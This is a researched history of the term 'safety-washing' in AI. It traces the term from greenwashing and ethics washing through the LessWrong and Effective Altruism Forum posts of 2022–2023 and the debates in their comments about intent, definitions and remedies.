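# The origin and spread of the term safety-washing in AI

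## Greenwashing, ethics washing and the words this history needs

Safety-washing means giving a false impression of safety, or of commitment to safety, in AI development. The term is almost always used to accuse an AI company, laboratory or researcher of looking more careful than they are, or of passing off other work as safety work. For example, a company might announce a safety team but give it no say over which products go on sale. A critic who called the announcement safety-washing would mean that the team exists mainly to make the company look careful.

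"Safety-washing" is one of several English words ending in "-washing". The best known is "greenwashing", which means misleadingly presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. People disagree about who can fairly be accused of safety-washing, whether it has to be intentional, and who coined the term. The same disagreements arose earlier over greenwashing, so this section starts with that word.

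### Whitewash and greenwash

Whitewash is a cheap paint, usually made of lime and water. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of the noun to about 1584 and of the verb to 1591, both in the sense of painting. Because whitewash hides a stain without removing it, the verb later came to mean covering up a fault. In 1762 the English playwright George Colman wrote that people "blackened" in one political paper, the North Briton, were "white-washed" in another, the Auditor. Words for washes of other colours followed, also in the literal sense. Wiktionary's *-wash* entry quotes Joshua Fawcett complaining in 1848 that coats of "yellowwash" had filled up the carving around a Yorkshire doorway.

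"Greenwash" works as a pun because green is both a colour of paint and the usual name for environmental politics. Some later words of this type name no colour but are still easy to understand, such as "humanewashing", for doubtful claims of kind treatment on meat and dairy labels. Grammarphobia's *Greenwashing and pinkwashing* (2022), a post on a blog about English usage, includes it in a long list of such words. The post also shows that one word can be used for quite different things. In 2002 the director of a breast cancer charity used "pinkwashing" to describe companies that had co-opted breast cancer awareness; by 2011 the writer Sarah Schulman was using it to describe an Israeli campaign about gay rights. Before 2022, critics of AI companies were already using similar terms, including "machinewashing" and "ethics washing", the use of ethics boards, principles or ethical language to look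 responsible without changing conduct.

Most accounts credit the term "greenwashing" to a 1986 essay about hotels by Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist. *What Is Greenwashing?*, a guide from the US environmental group NRDC, says Westerveld was a student visiting a hotel in Fiji when he noticed that it asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels also lowered the hotel's laundry bill.

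Greenwashing as a practice dates from the 1960s, and some accounts mistakenly give that date for the name as well. *Greenwashing*, an encyclopedia article (Myers, 2024), shows how the two can be confused. Its summary describes the term as "coined in 1986" in one sentence and greenwashing as "originating in the mid-1960s" in the next. The body of the article is clearer, explaining that car, chemical, oil and utility companies began to promote themselves as friends of the environment in the mid-1960s, in response to a growing environmental movement. That was nearly two decades before the earliest recorded use of the name.

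### Coining, attesting and popularising

The 1986 date also doesn't settle who first used the word. To coin a word is to invent it, which may leave no record. An attestation is a dated text that contains the word, and the first attestation is the earliest one found so far, so a better search could always find an earlier one. To popularise a word is to bring it into general use, and the person who does that is often not the inventor.

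In *Earth Day 2024* (2024), an opinion piece in the Pike County Courier, a local newspaper, Westerveld called greenwashing "a term that I'd coined in 1986", recalling the coinage 38 years later. Grammarphobia searched databases of books, newspapers and scholarship for the original essay and did not find it. This should not count for much against Westerveld, since such databases could easily lack a 1986 essay from a small publication.

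The blog did find an earlier use of "greenwash", in a Louisville Times editorial of August 10, 1983, three years before the hotel essay. The editorial attacked a plan for a belt of open land between two Colorado cities, Louisville and Lafayette, calling it an "open space whitewash which should be renamed the 'political greenwash'". The sense is close to Westerveld's, although the target was local politics and not a business. Westerveld was therefore not the first person to put "greenwash" into print, but may still have invented "greenwashing" independently. The word is a simple combination of "green" and "whitewash", and it would not be very surprising if several people came up with it separately.

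Dictionary dates are later still, and they differ without conflicting because each belongs to a particular form of the word. Grammarphobia reports that the Oxford English Dictionary has the noun "greenwash" from 1987, in the journal of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the verb from 1989, in the Daily Telegraph, and "greenwashing" from April 1990, in a Californian newspaper. Merriam-Webster's *greenwashing* entry also has 1990. Word Spy, a website that collects new words, has 1989 and quotes the same Telegraph sentence. Dating safety-washing requires the same caution, because writers also spell it "safetywashing" and "safety washing", and a search for one spelling can miss the others.

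Myers credits *The Greenpeace Book of Greenwash* (1992) with popularising the word. In it, the environmental organisation Greenpeace profiled nine multinational companies that had spent heavily on a green image. Myers dates the word's entry into the Oxford English Dictionary to 1999. edie's news item *BP Amoco wins greenwash award for solar petrol stations* attributes the recognition to the tenth edition of the Concise Oxford, a smaller dictionary, whose editors described the word as formed "on the pattern of whitewash". By then the word was in general use. Many writers since have credited Westerveld with coining it, but this is rather weak evidence that he did, since they may all be repeating one another.

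### The parts of a washing charge

The hotel towels show what an accuser has to claim. People value a quality, in this case care for the environment, and guests think better of a hotel that seems to have it, which gives the hotel a reason to display it. The hotel does so with a printed card in the bathroom, which costs less than actually caring for the environment, and the way it otherwise runs its business doesn't match the card. Without that mismatch, the card would be ordinary, accurate advertising.

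In their review of the academic literature on greenwashing, Koch and Denner (2025), communication researchers at the University of Mainz, give a large role to an organisation's audience. Customers, investors and others press organisations to improve their environmental performance. Recognition from these groups relieves the pressure, and an organisation can sometimes win that recognition by publicising minor efforts. It may also gain financially. Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Greenwashing*, cite research that found greenwashing increases a firm's value.

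Green advertising can be expensive and still be cheaper than changing what factories do. According to Myers, by the first Earth Day in 1970 companies were spending about $1 billion a year on it, much more than they spent on environmental research and development.

Greenwashing can involve actions as well as words. The campaign group Corporate Watch gave the oil company BP Amoco the award that edie reported. BP had fitted petrol stations with solar-powered pumps and told customers that they could "fill your tank with sunshine". The solar power was real, but the pumps still dispensed petrol. This fits Word Spy's definition of greenwashing well, since the definition centres on token initiatives that hide or deflect criticism of existing practices. One of the site's examples is a public-relations campaign to rename sewage sludge "biosolids". An AI laboratory can similarly relabel its work by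 describing ordinary product improvement as safety research.

Koch and Denner classify the means of greenwashing by whether the information is false, vague, irrelevant or selective. A company can therefore greenwash without lying. The claim that reusing towels saves water, for example, is true. Showing that every statement was true doesn't fully answer a charge of washing, because the complaint may be about the overall impression. Greenwashing covers only cases where an organisation makes itself look greener than it is, and researchers call the opposite "greenhushing".

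### Whether the culprit has to mean it

Scholars have studied greenwashing for three decades without agreeing on a definition. Koch and Denner collected 646 definitions from 332 articles and found that 38.9% of them described a gap between claims and practice, while only 11.1% explicitly mentioned intent. They leave intent out of their own definition, which is a discrepancy between an organisation's environmental communication and practice in which it comes across as greener than it is.

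The figure of 11.1% probably understates how many scholars think of greenwashing as deliberate, because it covers only definitions that use words such as "intentional" or "deliberate". But 38.4% of the definitions named a purpose, most often building a favourable image, and having a purpose usually implies intent. So do the words "deceptive" and "deceiving", which Koch and Denner counted under another heading.

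Spaniol and colleagues worked from 79 scholarly definitions and came to the opposite conclusion. On their account an accuser needs to establish all of the following:

- an environmental claim
- by a private-sector organisation
- in marketing a product or service
- which the organisation cannot substantiate
- and which it made with deceptive intent
- in order to gain a competitive advantage.

The team developed this list in workshops, regrouping the attributes until no arrangement seemed better. The list is therefore a considered proposal for how people should use the word, but Koch and Denner's count is better evidence of how they do use it.

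Regulators have also had to decide whether greenwashing requires intent. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial supervision in the EU, treats greenwashing as statements, actions or communications that "do not clearly and fairly reflect" how sustainable a company or financial product is. According to ESMA's *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024), misleading claims can arise with or without intent, but supervisors may treat intent or negligence as an aggravating factor. Merriam-Webster likewise defines the word by appearance and reality, without mentioning motive. The Concise Oxford definition, however, begins with "disinformation", which usually implies an intent to deceive.

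Under ESMA's approach, the offence is the gap between what a company claimed and what it did, and intent makes it worse. An outsider can therefore make the case by comparing the two. Under Spaniol and colleagues' definition, the outsider also needs evidence of what people inside the company were thinking, which usually means internal documents or a confession. This narrower definition protects companies that made an honest mistake, but it also makes the charge nearly impossible to prove from outside, so ESMA's approach looks more workable.

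This problem is harder for safety-washing, because many people in AI sincerely believe that their work is safety work and their critics sincerely believe that it is not. Definitions of greenwashing are also overwhelmingly about businesses; only 2.0% of those in Koch and Denner's sample extended to countries or individuals. But critics accuse individual researchers of safety-washing too, and sometimes a whole field.

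### AI safety and the people who argue about it

AI safety is work meant to prevent harm from AI systems, though the groups in this history disagree about which harms count and which methods help. One part of the field is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of the concern behind alignment research is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Roughly, the worry is that a very capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage.

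Capabilities are what an AI system can do in general, such as reasoning, writing computer code or answering questions. Researchers usually measure them with benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring and comparing models. There are also benchmarks for safety. Safety and capabilities are distinct in principle, but the same work can improve both. A chatbot that follows instructions more faithfully is better aligned in one sense, and it is also a better product. A company that funds such work can truthfully call it alignment research, and a critic can truthfully say that the company would have done it anyway. The commercial motive was easier to recognize in the hotel's case, because everyone understood that the hotel would save money on laundry.

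AI washing is a different charge, that a company has overstated how much artificial intelligence its product contains.

Two communities do most of the arguing. The first writes mainly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, public sites where professional researchers and amateurs post essays and debate them in the comments. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have concluded that reducing existential risk from AI is among the best ways to do it. Some contributors to these sites work or have worked at the AI companies they discuss.

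The second community is AI ethics researchers, who draw on computer science, law and the social sciences. They study harms that AI systems already cause or worsen, such as discrimination, surveillance and the poor treatment of the workers who label data. Many distrust talk of existential risk because they think it draws attention away from those harms and flatters the companies responsible.

A forum writer who complains of safety-washing probably means that a project will do nothing to prevent catastrophe, while an ethics researcher may mean that the talk of catastrophe is itself for show. The forum sense is better documented, beginning with Adam Scholl's proposal of the term on LessWrong in 2022.

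## The forum posts of 2022 and 2023 that defined the term

Adam Scholl posted *Safetywashing* on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum on 1 July 2022. It takes about two minutes to read, and roughly half of it discusses an oil company and hotels. Lizka Vaintrob posted *Beware safety-washing*, a longer piece with a similar warning, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 January 2023. She had drafted it before she saw Scholl's post. Neither writer accused a company by name, but both described what would count as safety-washing. In the comments, readers argued about who deserved the label and whether the term would help.

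### A butterfly preserve, hotel towels and an unnamed company

The oil company Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to Scholl, it spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present the preserve as evidence of its care for the environment. In a footnote, he traced the claim to a book, *The Corporate Planet*, which from the parts he had sampled seemed "about as pro-Chevron as you'd expect from the title", and added that he "wouldn't be stunned if the claim were misleading". He had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, and the figures had passed a rough plausibility check, but the contrast between the two budgets, on which the example depends, comes from one hostile source.

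Scholl then turned to the hotel signs about towels. He guessed that the signs do the environment slightly more good than harm, and he was sure that people who "earnestly care" put some of them up. But he complained that this concern seemed to depend on money. He suspected that hotels would worry less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper, and that Chevron would worry less about the El Segundo Blue, the butterfly in its preserve, if environmental regulations cost it less.

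By this reasoning, an accuser has to judge whether a company would still be concerned if concern were no longer profitable. That is easier than proving intent to deceive, but it would also condemn ordinary safety work. Airlines would probably spend less on maintenance if crashes cost them nothing, yet nobody calls aircraft maintenance a sham. A suspect motive supports a charge of washing only when the company also looks better than it is, a condition that Scholl's definition of greenwashing includes. In a comment, he suggested a tongue-in-cheek test for people who profess concern about AI alignment, based on whether they hope their audience will react like the sea mammals in an advertisement by the chemical company DuPont. The animals danced to Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" in celebration of double-hulled oil tankers.

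Alignment was attracting more resources, attention and people every year. Scholl expected this growth to produce false claims, because people would have more to gain by portraying "themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are". He never defined safety-washing separately, so this description has to serve as his definition.

Scholl thought some of this was happening already. His example was a new company that planned to train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. An API is an interface through which one program can operate another, such as a booking system or a payment service. The company called its plan the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's argument, the training would help with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences, and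 because people often wish AI systems could act more easily in the physical world, which a system that can use all the APIs can do.

Scholl did not rebut this argument, and in another footnote he limited the accusation. He had not spoken to anyone at the company and knew its plans only from its website. He guessed that the project would make it harder to keep very capable AI safe, but he "might be missing something". One company's website can illustrate his prediction but is hardly evidence that false claims were becoming more common.

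Scholl ends the post by proposing the term "safetywashing". He reasoned that people more easily notice things that have good "handles", meaning short and memorable names, and can more easily avoid what they notice. He had searched LessWrong and Google for the word beforehand and found little, though a commenter later recalled hearing it in 2018.

Another commenter thought "safewashing" would be a closer match for "greenwashing", but noted that people say "AI safety" more often than "safe AI". When LessWrong's users later reviewed the best posts of 2022, the user habryka reported using the term at least once every week or two, but didn't know whether it had come from Scholl's post. habryka spelled it "safetwashing", so a search for the usual spellings would miss the review. Forum writers were still linking to *Safetywashing* in March 2026.

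### Hendrycks's questionnaire

The highest-scoring comment came from Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote that he and his colleagues had introduced X-Risk Sheets because of safety-washing. The sheets are a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk, or "x-risk". To fill one in, researchers have to explain their thinking and "collect evidence that they're not just advancing capabilities".

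Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had published the form in June, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They worried that a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure simply by making the model more intelligent, which may make it either safer or more dangerous. Suppose one team improves a model's safety score without changing its general capabilities, while another team improves both. Even if the two safety scores are identical, only the first team has clearly made its model safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the unwanted gains in general capabilities "capabilities externalities".

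Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered the kind of argument that Scholl attributed to the API company. They wrote that training a language model on what users prefer in tasks such as summarising text or writing code may just make it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They advised measuring a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. A later study by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), also called *Safetywashing* and with Hendrycks as the last author, took up the problem of telling the two effects apart.

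The X-Risk Sheet has fifteen questions, of which authors answer seven in writing and eight with a checkbox. In writing, they explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk, directly or indirectly, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also explain how it improves safety more than capabilities, and how it might hasten capabilities or the onset of existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the last of these a "devil's advocate question" and meant it to press authors to name their work's weaknesses.

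A tick in a box generally counts against the paper. For example, authors tick one box if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions and another if the work advances tasks usually regarded as capabilities research. Another box covers skills that general cognitive ability strongly predicts in humans, on the theory that these skills may also go along with general intelligence in machines. The form has no pass mark, and according to the instructions at the top, no single answer determines whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

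As an example, Hendrycks linked to the sheet in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper he and his co-authors had posted the day before. They had collected 6,707 questions from public forecasting platforms to test how well AI models predict events.

The idea reminded a user called Bird Concept of the safety questionnaires that psychology undergraduates fill in before they run a study. Most students did what they wanted anyway, then adjusted their answers just before the deadline so that the faculty would let them proceed. Bird Concept thought the forecasting sheet might be a similar case. Its first answer was that automated forecasting could help settle factual questions that influence political leaders, and so put humanity "in a better place to deal with the global turbulence" created by AI. Bird Concept objected that, at that level of abstraction, most AI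 papers can be said to help with existential risk, whether or not they do. The commenter had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. Bird Concept thought that if the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, and the forms would "mostly increase safetywashing".

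TW123, who worked for Hendrycks but had not shown him the reply, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they were much more likely to exploit vagueness, blog posts and personal influence. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers would still have told funders that their paper was relevant to safety, and Bird Concept would have had nothing in writing to find unconvincing. A sheet also can't change with the audience, and it forces capabilities researchers either to admit what they are doing or to construct "a contorted and falsifiable argument otherwise". TW123 would have been a bit worried to see the form at every conference, and preferred to require it only for papers that claimed to be about AI safety or whose authors wanted AI safety money.

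Readers gave Hendrycks's comment 74 points, Bird Concept's objection 27 and TW123's answer 12, although fewer people may have read that far down.

The forecasting sheet supports TW123 better than Bird Concept's quotation suggests. Further down the sheet, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* ticks the box for work that facilitates research towards general capabilities, and calls its relation to those capabilities "currently unclear". It would suggest "that safety researchers stop working on this problem" if the side effects proved difficult to avoid. It also warns that political leaders might put off urgent decisions while they wait for a reliable forecast. Authors who only wanted to look good would have left this out, but one of the paper's authors had helped to design the form, so the sheet is probably more candid than most would be.

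*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a paper about catching AI models when they contradict themselves, was a more mixed example a year later. It answered the question of how the work improves safety more than capabilities in a single sentence, saying roughly that the team had deliberately removed all capabilities ideas from the paper. This says little about how much the work improves safety. But the paper answered "Not applicable" on direct effects, because its tests could only detect unsafe systems and it had no recommendations for building safe ones. A team that was merely safety-washing would very probably have claimed a benefit there.

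Bird Concept's worry about pressure applies better where money is at stake than to these two teams, which were free to make modest claims. Soon after the exchange, the organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, part of a leading machine-learning conference, offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who "adequately explain how their work relates to AI x-risk". Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk, so a vague sentence should not have been enough to win. Still, the awards gave researchers a reason to find a connection between their work and existential risk. TW123's proposal has a similar weakness, since researchers who want AI safety money have the strongest reason to exaggerate their work's contribution to safety.

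A commenter called Valentine saw greenwashing and safety-washing as consequences of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. In the later review of Scholl's post, the user trevor complained that it did nothing to prepare readers for how this happens in practice. Both adversaries and wishful thinkers adapt to what a community has learned to expect. If that is right, a questionnaire could work well for its first few users but less well once everybody knows what a good answer looks like.

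### People who mislead themselves

Some commenters worried less about cynical companies than about well-meaning people. MathiasKB wrote that greenwashing and safety-washing give such people "a false impression that they are meaningfully contributing". Bans on plastic straws, for example, let people feel they have done something for the climate, although most green initiatives do not address the main causes of climate change.

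MathiasKB's own case was similar. The commenter had quit a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament, with only a strained account of how this would lead to safe AI. MathiasKB's real aim was to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety". Most people MathiasKB spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar errors, justifying their work by indirect benefits such as building the field, improving norms or gaining influence for later. MathiasKB wrote that these benefits are real, but that people should be very sceptical of work whose direct effects aren't promising.

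TW123 thought that people in the field already applied this suspicion too freely. A simple calculation shows that straws are a very small part of the environmental problem, but no such calculation shows that policy is a small part of the AI problem. A more cooperative world would probably develop AI more prudently, even if policy work is a hard way to bring about that cooperation. Scholl shared MathiasKB's concern and added that people in AI can easily make things worse by accident. In his experience, they often conclude that working on capabilities will somehow help with safety just because an organisation's leaders pay "lip service to safety concerns".

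MathiasKB was really using the word for self-deception, which differs from what Chevron did in its television advertisements. The user jimrandomh doubted that even the API company's claim would deceive anyone who thought about it, but expected safety-washing to work, as greenwashing does, on people who are inattentive, not very smart or motivated to believe it. It would hinder attempts to pressure AI companies through politicians and the public, and would help some capabilities researchers feel better about their jobs. A company might also make such a claim to signal that it belongs with the people who care about AI safety. Even an absurd claim can then succeed unless somebody objects, and few people have time to criticise the strategies of minor AI companies.

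To counter safety-washing, Andrew Critch urged people to say "existential safety" or "x-safety" more often, because a company can attach the plain word "safety" to almost anything. TW123 thought these terms were also better than "alignment", a vague term for something that developers can sometimes improve without clearly reducing existential risk.

### Vaintrob's tactics, harms and remedies

Vaintrob wrote in a personal capacity and said she was no expert. In a footnote, she said she had noticed Scholl's "very similar post" only after drafting her own, and had published anyway because hers was more detailed and some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum might not have seen his. This is some evidence that people could arrive at the word independently, but it isn't strong, because she did not say where she got the word and Scholl's readers had already had six months to use it in conversation.

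In *Beware safety-washing* she defined the practice as "misleading people" into believing, wrongly, that a product or practice is safe or that a company gives safety a high priority. She compared it with greenwashing and also with humanewashing. One survey that she cited, by a food marketing firm, had found that animal-welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. She had no comparable figure for AI, but the motive she described is similar. More and more people believe that powerful AI is very dangerous, and actual safety is hard and potentially costly, so a company might want to overstate how much it works on safety. It could do so in several ways:

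- choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrating on that
- talking about "safety" when it means other qualities that the public might want in an AI, such as being unbiased and not hateful
- starting or expanding a safety team and featuring it in the media, but giving it little power
- promoting the idea that concerns about AI safety are crazy.

Spreading the idea that safety concerns are crazy doesn't fit Vaintrob's definition very well, because a company that ridicules the concerns isn't pretending to share them. Ridicule does make the company's own neglect look more reasonable, though. The other tactics fit, and Vaintrob allowed that some of them might be better than doing nothing.

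She listed four harms. First, terms lose their meaning, so that even people who work on the problem become confused about what matters. Second, people who don't know what a company is really doing may accidentally do harm, for example by working for it or investing in it. Third, a false sense of progress can leave everyone less prepared. Hendrycks and Mazeika had treated a false sense of security mainly as a future danger, since many companies in 2022 had no safety research team. Fourth, a company that can win approval with a label has less reason to reduce the harm it causes.

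The remedies in *Beware safety-washing* overlap with those in the comments on Scholl's post. Like the commenters, Vaintrob suggested using more specific terms such as "existential safety". She wanted people in the field to seek outside criticism and consider whether their own work was useless or harmful. Outside bodies could set standards, as the Certified Humane label does for farms, although companies might find ways to game them. She also wanted critics to call out safety-washing and explain exactly why the work falls short. She guessed that for most people none of this was the most valuable thing to work on.

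One commenter had studied the Fair Trade movement, which certifies goods from producers in poorer countries. The commenter wrote that when major companies joined the movement, existing standards seemed to weaken and weak certification schemes multiplied. They tentatively concluded that AI laboratories should have a limited and closely watched say in safety decisions, but thought that shutting them out entirely would be counterproductive.

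Another reader of *Beware safety-washing* found the charge too mild and named companies, describing what had happened with Google and DeepMind, and with OpenAI and Microsoft, as "existential safety washing". The reader argued that these companies' existential safety teams had placated the people most worried about existential safety, who ought to be trying other things, such as pushing for a moratorium. This is a problem for Critch's and Vaintrob's remedies. A more exact term excludes companies that only want to talk about biased chatbots, but a company can set up a powerless existential safety team as easily as a powerless safety team.

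### The word as a "bludgeon"

Another commenter agreed that companies would safety-wash, because marketing yourself as good is always cheaper than being good, but saw a difference from greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The commenter feared that people would use the term "as a bludgeon against anyone who doesn't agree" with them about the best approach, and gave the example of applying it to talk about bias under the name of safety. The commenter reasoned that developers who want a harmless AI in future presumably need to make it harmless now, which includes making sure it isn't biased or hateful.

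Vaintrob replied that this was a good point and that she did not want more bludgeons, but she doubted that the correct approach to the climate or to humane food was as well known as the commenter implied. She also distinguished between reasons a developer might work on, for example, reducing sexism in AI systems. One developer might fear that AI will kill everyone and treat removing sexist remarks as practice in controlling it. Another might think sexism is important in itself, which she called very good but very different from reducing existential risk. She was worried about a third, who finds AI safety really hard, knows how to make some progress on sexism, and so works on that and calls it safety.

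The commenter answered with a case that Vaintrob had left out. Suppose a researcher concludes that AI could be very dangerous, through misuse or through misaligned weapons and medical systems that cause many deaths, but finds the arguments for existential risk flimsy and the threat remote. The researcher therefore directs a team towards present and medium-term dangers. The commenter held this view and said that others did too, "some perhaps secretly". Such a researcher is literally making AI safer and can fairly call the work AI safety, but could still be accused of safety-washing. Like Vaintrob, the commenter hoped that the term "existential safety" would clear up much of the confusion.

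The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to everything on Vaintrob's list. An outsider with access to the facts doesn't need a view on how to make AI safe to find out whether a safety team can delay a product, or whether a company has provided the resources it promised for safety research. The term risks becoming a bludgeon when someone uses it to accuse a company of choosing the wrong kind of safety work, because the accuser then has to assume an answer to a question the field is arguing about. Scholl's example of the API company is an accusation of this kind, so his footnote about what he might be missing is rather important.

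### How the two definitions differ

Scholl wrote about people who misrepresent "themselves or their projects", so his definition can apply to a single researcher or a charity as well as to a company. Vaintrob warned about "some groups working on AI", but her definition and her list of tactics are about companies. Scholl describes people who pretend to be useful for alignment in particular, while Vaintrob describes companies that pretend that a product is safe or that safety is a priority.

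Neither definition strictly requires an intent to deceive. Scholl came closer to rejecting this requirement, since he said that only the "most central examples" of greenwashing involve deception and that sincere people put up some of the hotel signs. Vaintrob's word "misleading" can also cover accidents, but she presented the tactics she described as things a company might do to overstate its work. In a footnote to *Beware safety-washing*, she mentioned a Forbes article on ethics washing in AI that sorts the culprits into four groups, from those who act out of ignorance to those who brazenly lie. She did not say which groups she would count as safety-washers.

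The differences matter for the cases that the commenters raised. MathiasKB's traineeship could count as safety-washing under Scholl's definition, because it looked more useful than it was, but not under Vaintrob's, because it involved no company. The researcher who works on present dangers is probably not safety-washing under Scholl's definition if they claim only to make AI safer, and not to help with alignment. Under Vaintrob's, it depends on why the researcher chose that work. A developer who sincerely doubts the existential risk and one who avoids working on it because it is too hard might run identical projects under the same name, and an outsider could not easily tell them apart.

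## Earlier terms and a recollection of use in 2018

The main evidence that anyone used the term "safety-washing" in AI before July 2022 is a comment under Scholl's post. Replying to habryka's review, a user called jacquesthibs recalled hearing the term "a lot" while working on AI ethics in 2018, and said it had seemed "pretty well-known" then, at least among the people they talked to in that community.

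Scholl found this interesting. Scholl had searched before writing and found little, but allowed that "maybe I missed it" and called the word "a fairly natural riff", citing Vaintrob's post as an example. jacquesthibs suggested that the search had failed because most of the conversations took place on Twitter "and maybe Slack", a group messaging service. The links listed under Scholl's post date the results of the forum's review to 2 February 2024, so the exchange probably took place around that winter, at least five years after the conversations jacquesthibs described.

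### What the recollection can establish

There is no obvious reason to distrust jacquesthibs, who claimed no credit for the word, named a year and a community, and admitted not knowing how far the term had spread elsewhere. The account also fits Scholl's search. Slack messages are usually private and search engines index only some of Twitter, so a word could be common in both places yet appear in almost no Google results.

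But the comment doesn't reproduce any message from 2018, so it is a recollection rather than a recorded use of the term. The commenter also doesn't explain what people meant by the word. Someone in AI ethics might have used it for a company that advertised a biased or unreliable product as safe, whereas Scholl's complaint was about projects that pretend to help with alignment.

Alternatively, jacquesthibs may have been remembering "ethics washing". People tend to remember the gist of a conversation better than its exact words, and jacquesthibs was commenting under a post titled *Safetywashing*. "Ethics washing" was in print by 2018, was used in the same community and made a very similar complaint. Some critics explained it in terms of safety. In 2019 McMillan and Brown summarised it as the use of working groups, guidelines and manifestos to counter calls for regulation that would "ensure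 the safety of the public". However, a person who worked in AI ethics presumably knew the term well and would be less likely than an outsider to confuse the two.

If "safety-washing" had been well known in 2018, one might expect it to appear in later surveys of similar terms. In *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, the business ethics scholars Seele and Schultz (2022) collected definitions of this kind of charge from academic and press articles published between 2018 and 2020. They listed AI washing, ethics washing, ethical white-washing, ethics bluewashing and ethics theatre as competing terms, but not safety-washing. Their article came out in February 2022, five months before Scholl's post, so the post can't have influenced the list.

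This argument is weaker than it looks, because even the most successful of these words appeared rarely in scholarship. For *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "ethics washing" and its variants. As of April 2024, they found only 20 English-language documents with the term in the title, abstract or keywords. A less common word used mainly in chat could easily be absent from scholarship altogether.

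It seems plausible that some people in AI ethics said "safety-washing" in 2018, but rather less plausible that the word was well known. A single tweet from that year containing the word would confirm that it was in use.

### "Safewash" in workplace safety

No text dated before July 2022 has turned up that contains "safety-washing" in any of its usual spellings, whether about AI, self-driving cars, or workplace and product safety. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because ordinary search engines don't reliably match exact phrases and a proper search would have to include old social media posts.

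A similar term, "safewash", appeared in print more than six years earlier. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Annual Reports can encourage SafeWash!* (2015), which the Australian blog's author Kevin Jones posted on 10 December, recommended a paper on how companies report injuries to their workers. That paper, *Safewash! Risk attenuation and the (Mis)reporting of corporate safety performance to investors* by O'Neill, Flanagan and Clarke (2016), appeared in the March 2016 issue of *Safety Science* but was already online when Jones wrote. The issue date explains why SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Are wellbeing programs "safe washing" their OHS performance?* (2024) later dated the first use of "safewash" to 2016, although the blog itself had used the word in 2015.

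O'Neill, Flanagan and Clarke examined 239 annual reports that Australia's 50 largest listed companies issued between 1997 and 2009. Companies in hazardous industries published more injury figures than others, and more often, but investors could learn little from the extra figures about whether the companies were preventing serious injuries. The companies relied heavily on frequency rates, which combine injuries of very different severity into one number. A mining company that prevents many sprained ankles can report a falling rate even if a fatal explosion is as likely as before. Jones complained that many such companies also professed "safety first" or "zero harm".

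The charge is made against a company, as is usual with safety-washing, and the people misled are its investors. O’Neill and colleagues thought the evidence "appeared to demonstrate strategic efforts" to make serious safety failures less visible over time, which suggests intent. However, a summary of their research by PRI, a network of investors, refers to "conscious or unintentional omissions", so a company could apparently safewash without meaning to.

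"Safewash" was already in use in workplace safety by 2022 and may express the same idea, but nothing suggests that it spread from there to AI. The commenter who suggested "safewashing" to Scholl that year did not mention the earlier use.

### Ethics washing and Google's council

The earliest text in Seele and Schultz's table is a 2018 work by Ben Wagner, who asks in its title about a move "from ethics-washing to ethics-shopping". Wagner complained that governments and companies were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, so that "ethics" had become the new "industry self-regulation". Biddle and colleagues add that ethics washing requires a company to signal a commitment to ethics, so a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing.

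The usual example of ethics washing is a council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise on its AI principles, including hard cases such as facial recognition. People inside and outside Google objected to some of the members, and the company dissolved the council after nine days. In December 2019 the journalist Karen Hao called this "the most acute example" of ethics washing in AI in an article for MIT Technology Review.

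The way Google set up the council is better evidence for the charge than the council's short life. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their recommendations. The short life is weak evidence because Google closed the council over a dispute about who was on it, and a fake council would probably have been more useful to Google if it had lasted.

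Biddle and colleagues turned this into a general test of whether a company's ethics office is merely symbolic. They borrowed a theory from research on organisations that a unit has power if it controls something other units depend on, so that abolishing it would cause serious disruption. To pass the test, an ethics office must, to some degree, help the company cope with uncertainty (for example, about how a product will affect the public), be hard to replace, and be central to what other units do. Google's council would have struggled to pass, however thoughtful its members were.

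The test compares what a company signals with what it does, so an assessor doesn't need to decide which ethical theory is true. The test would work equally well for an AI company's safety team, though it can't show whether a team with real power is working on the right problem.

As with greenwashing, scholars disagree about whether ethics washing requires intent. Biddle and colleagues found definitions based on behaviour, on intentions and on both. They define it by behaviour alone, because outsiders can observe behaviour, but they don't reject definitions that mention intentions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger clearly alleged intent in a 2019 article about the EU's guidelines on AI, writing that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and to prevent or delay effective regulation.

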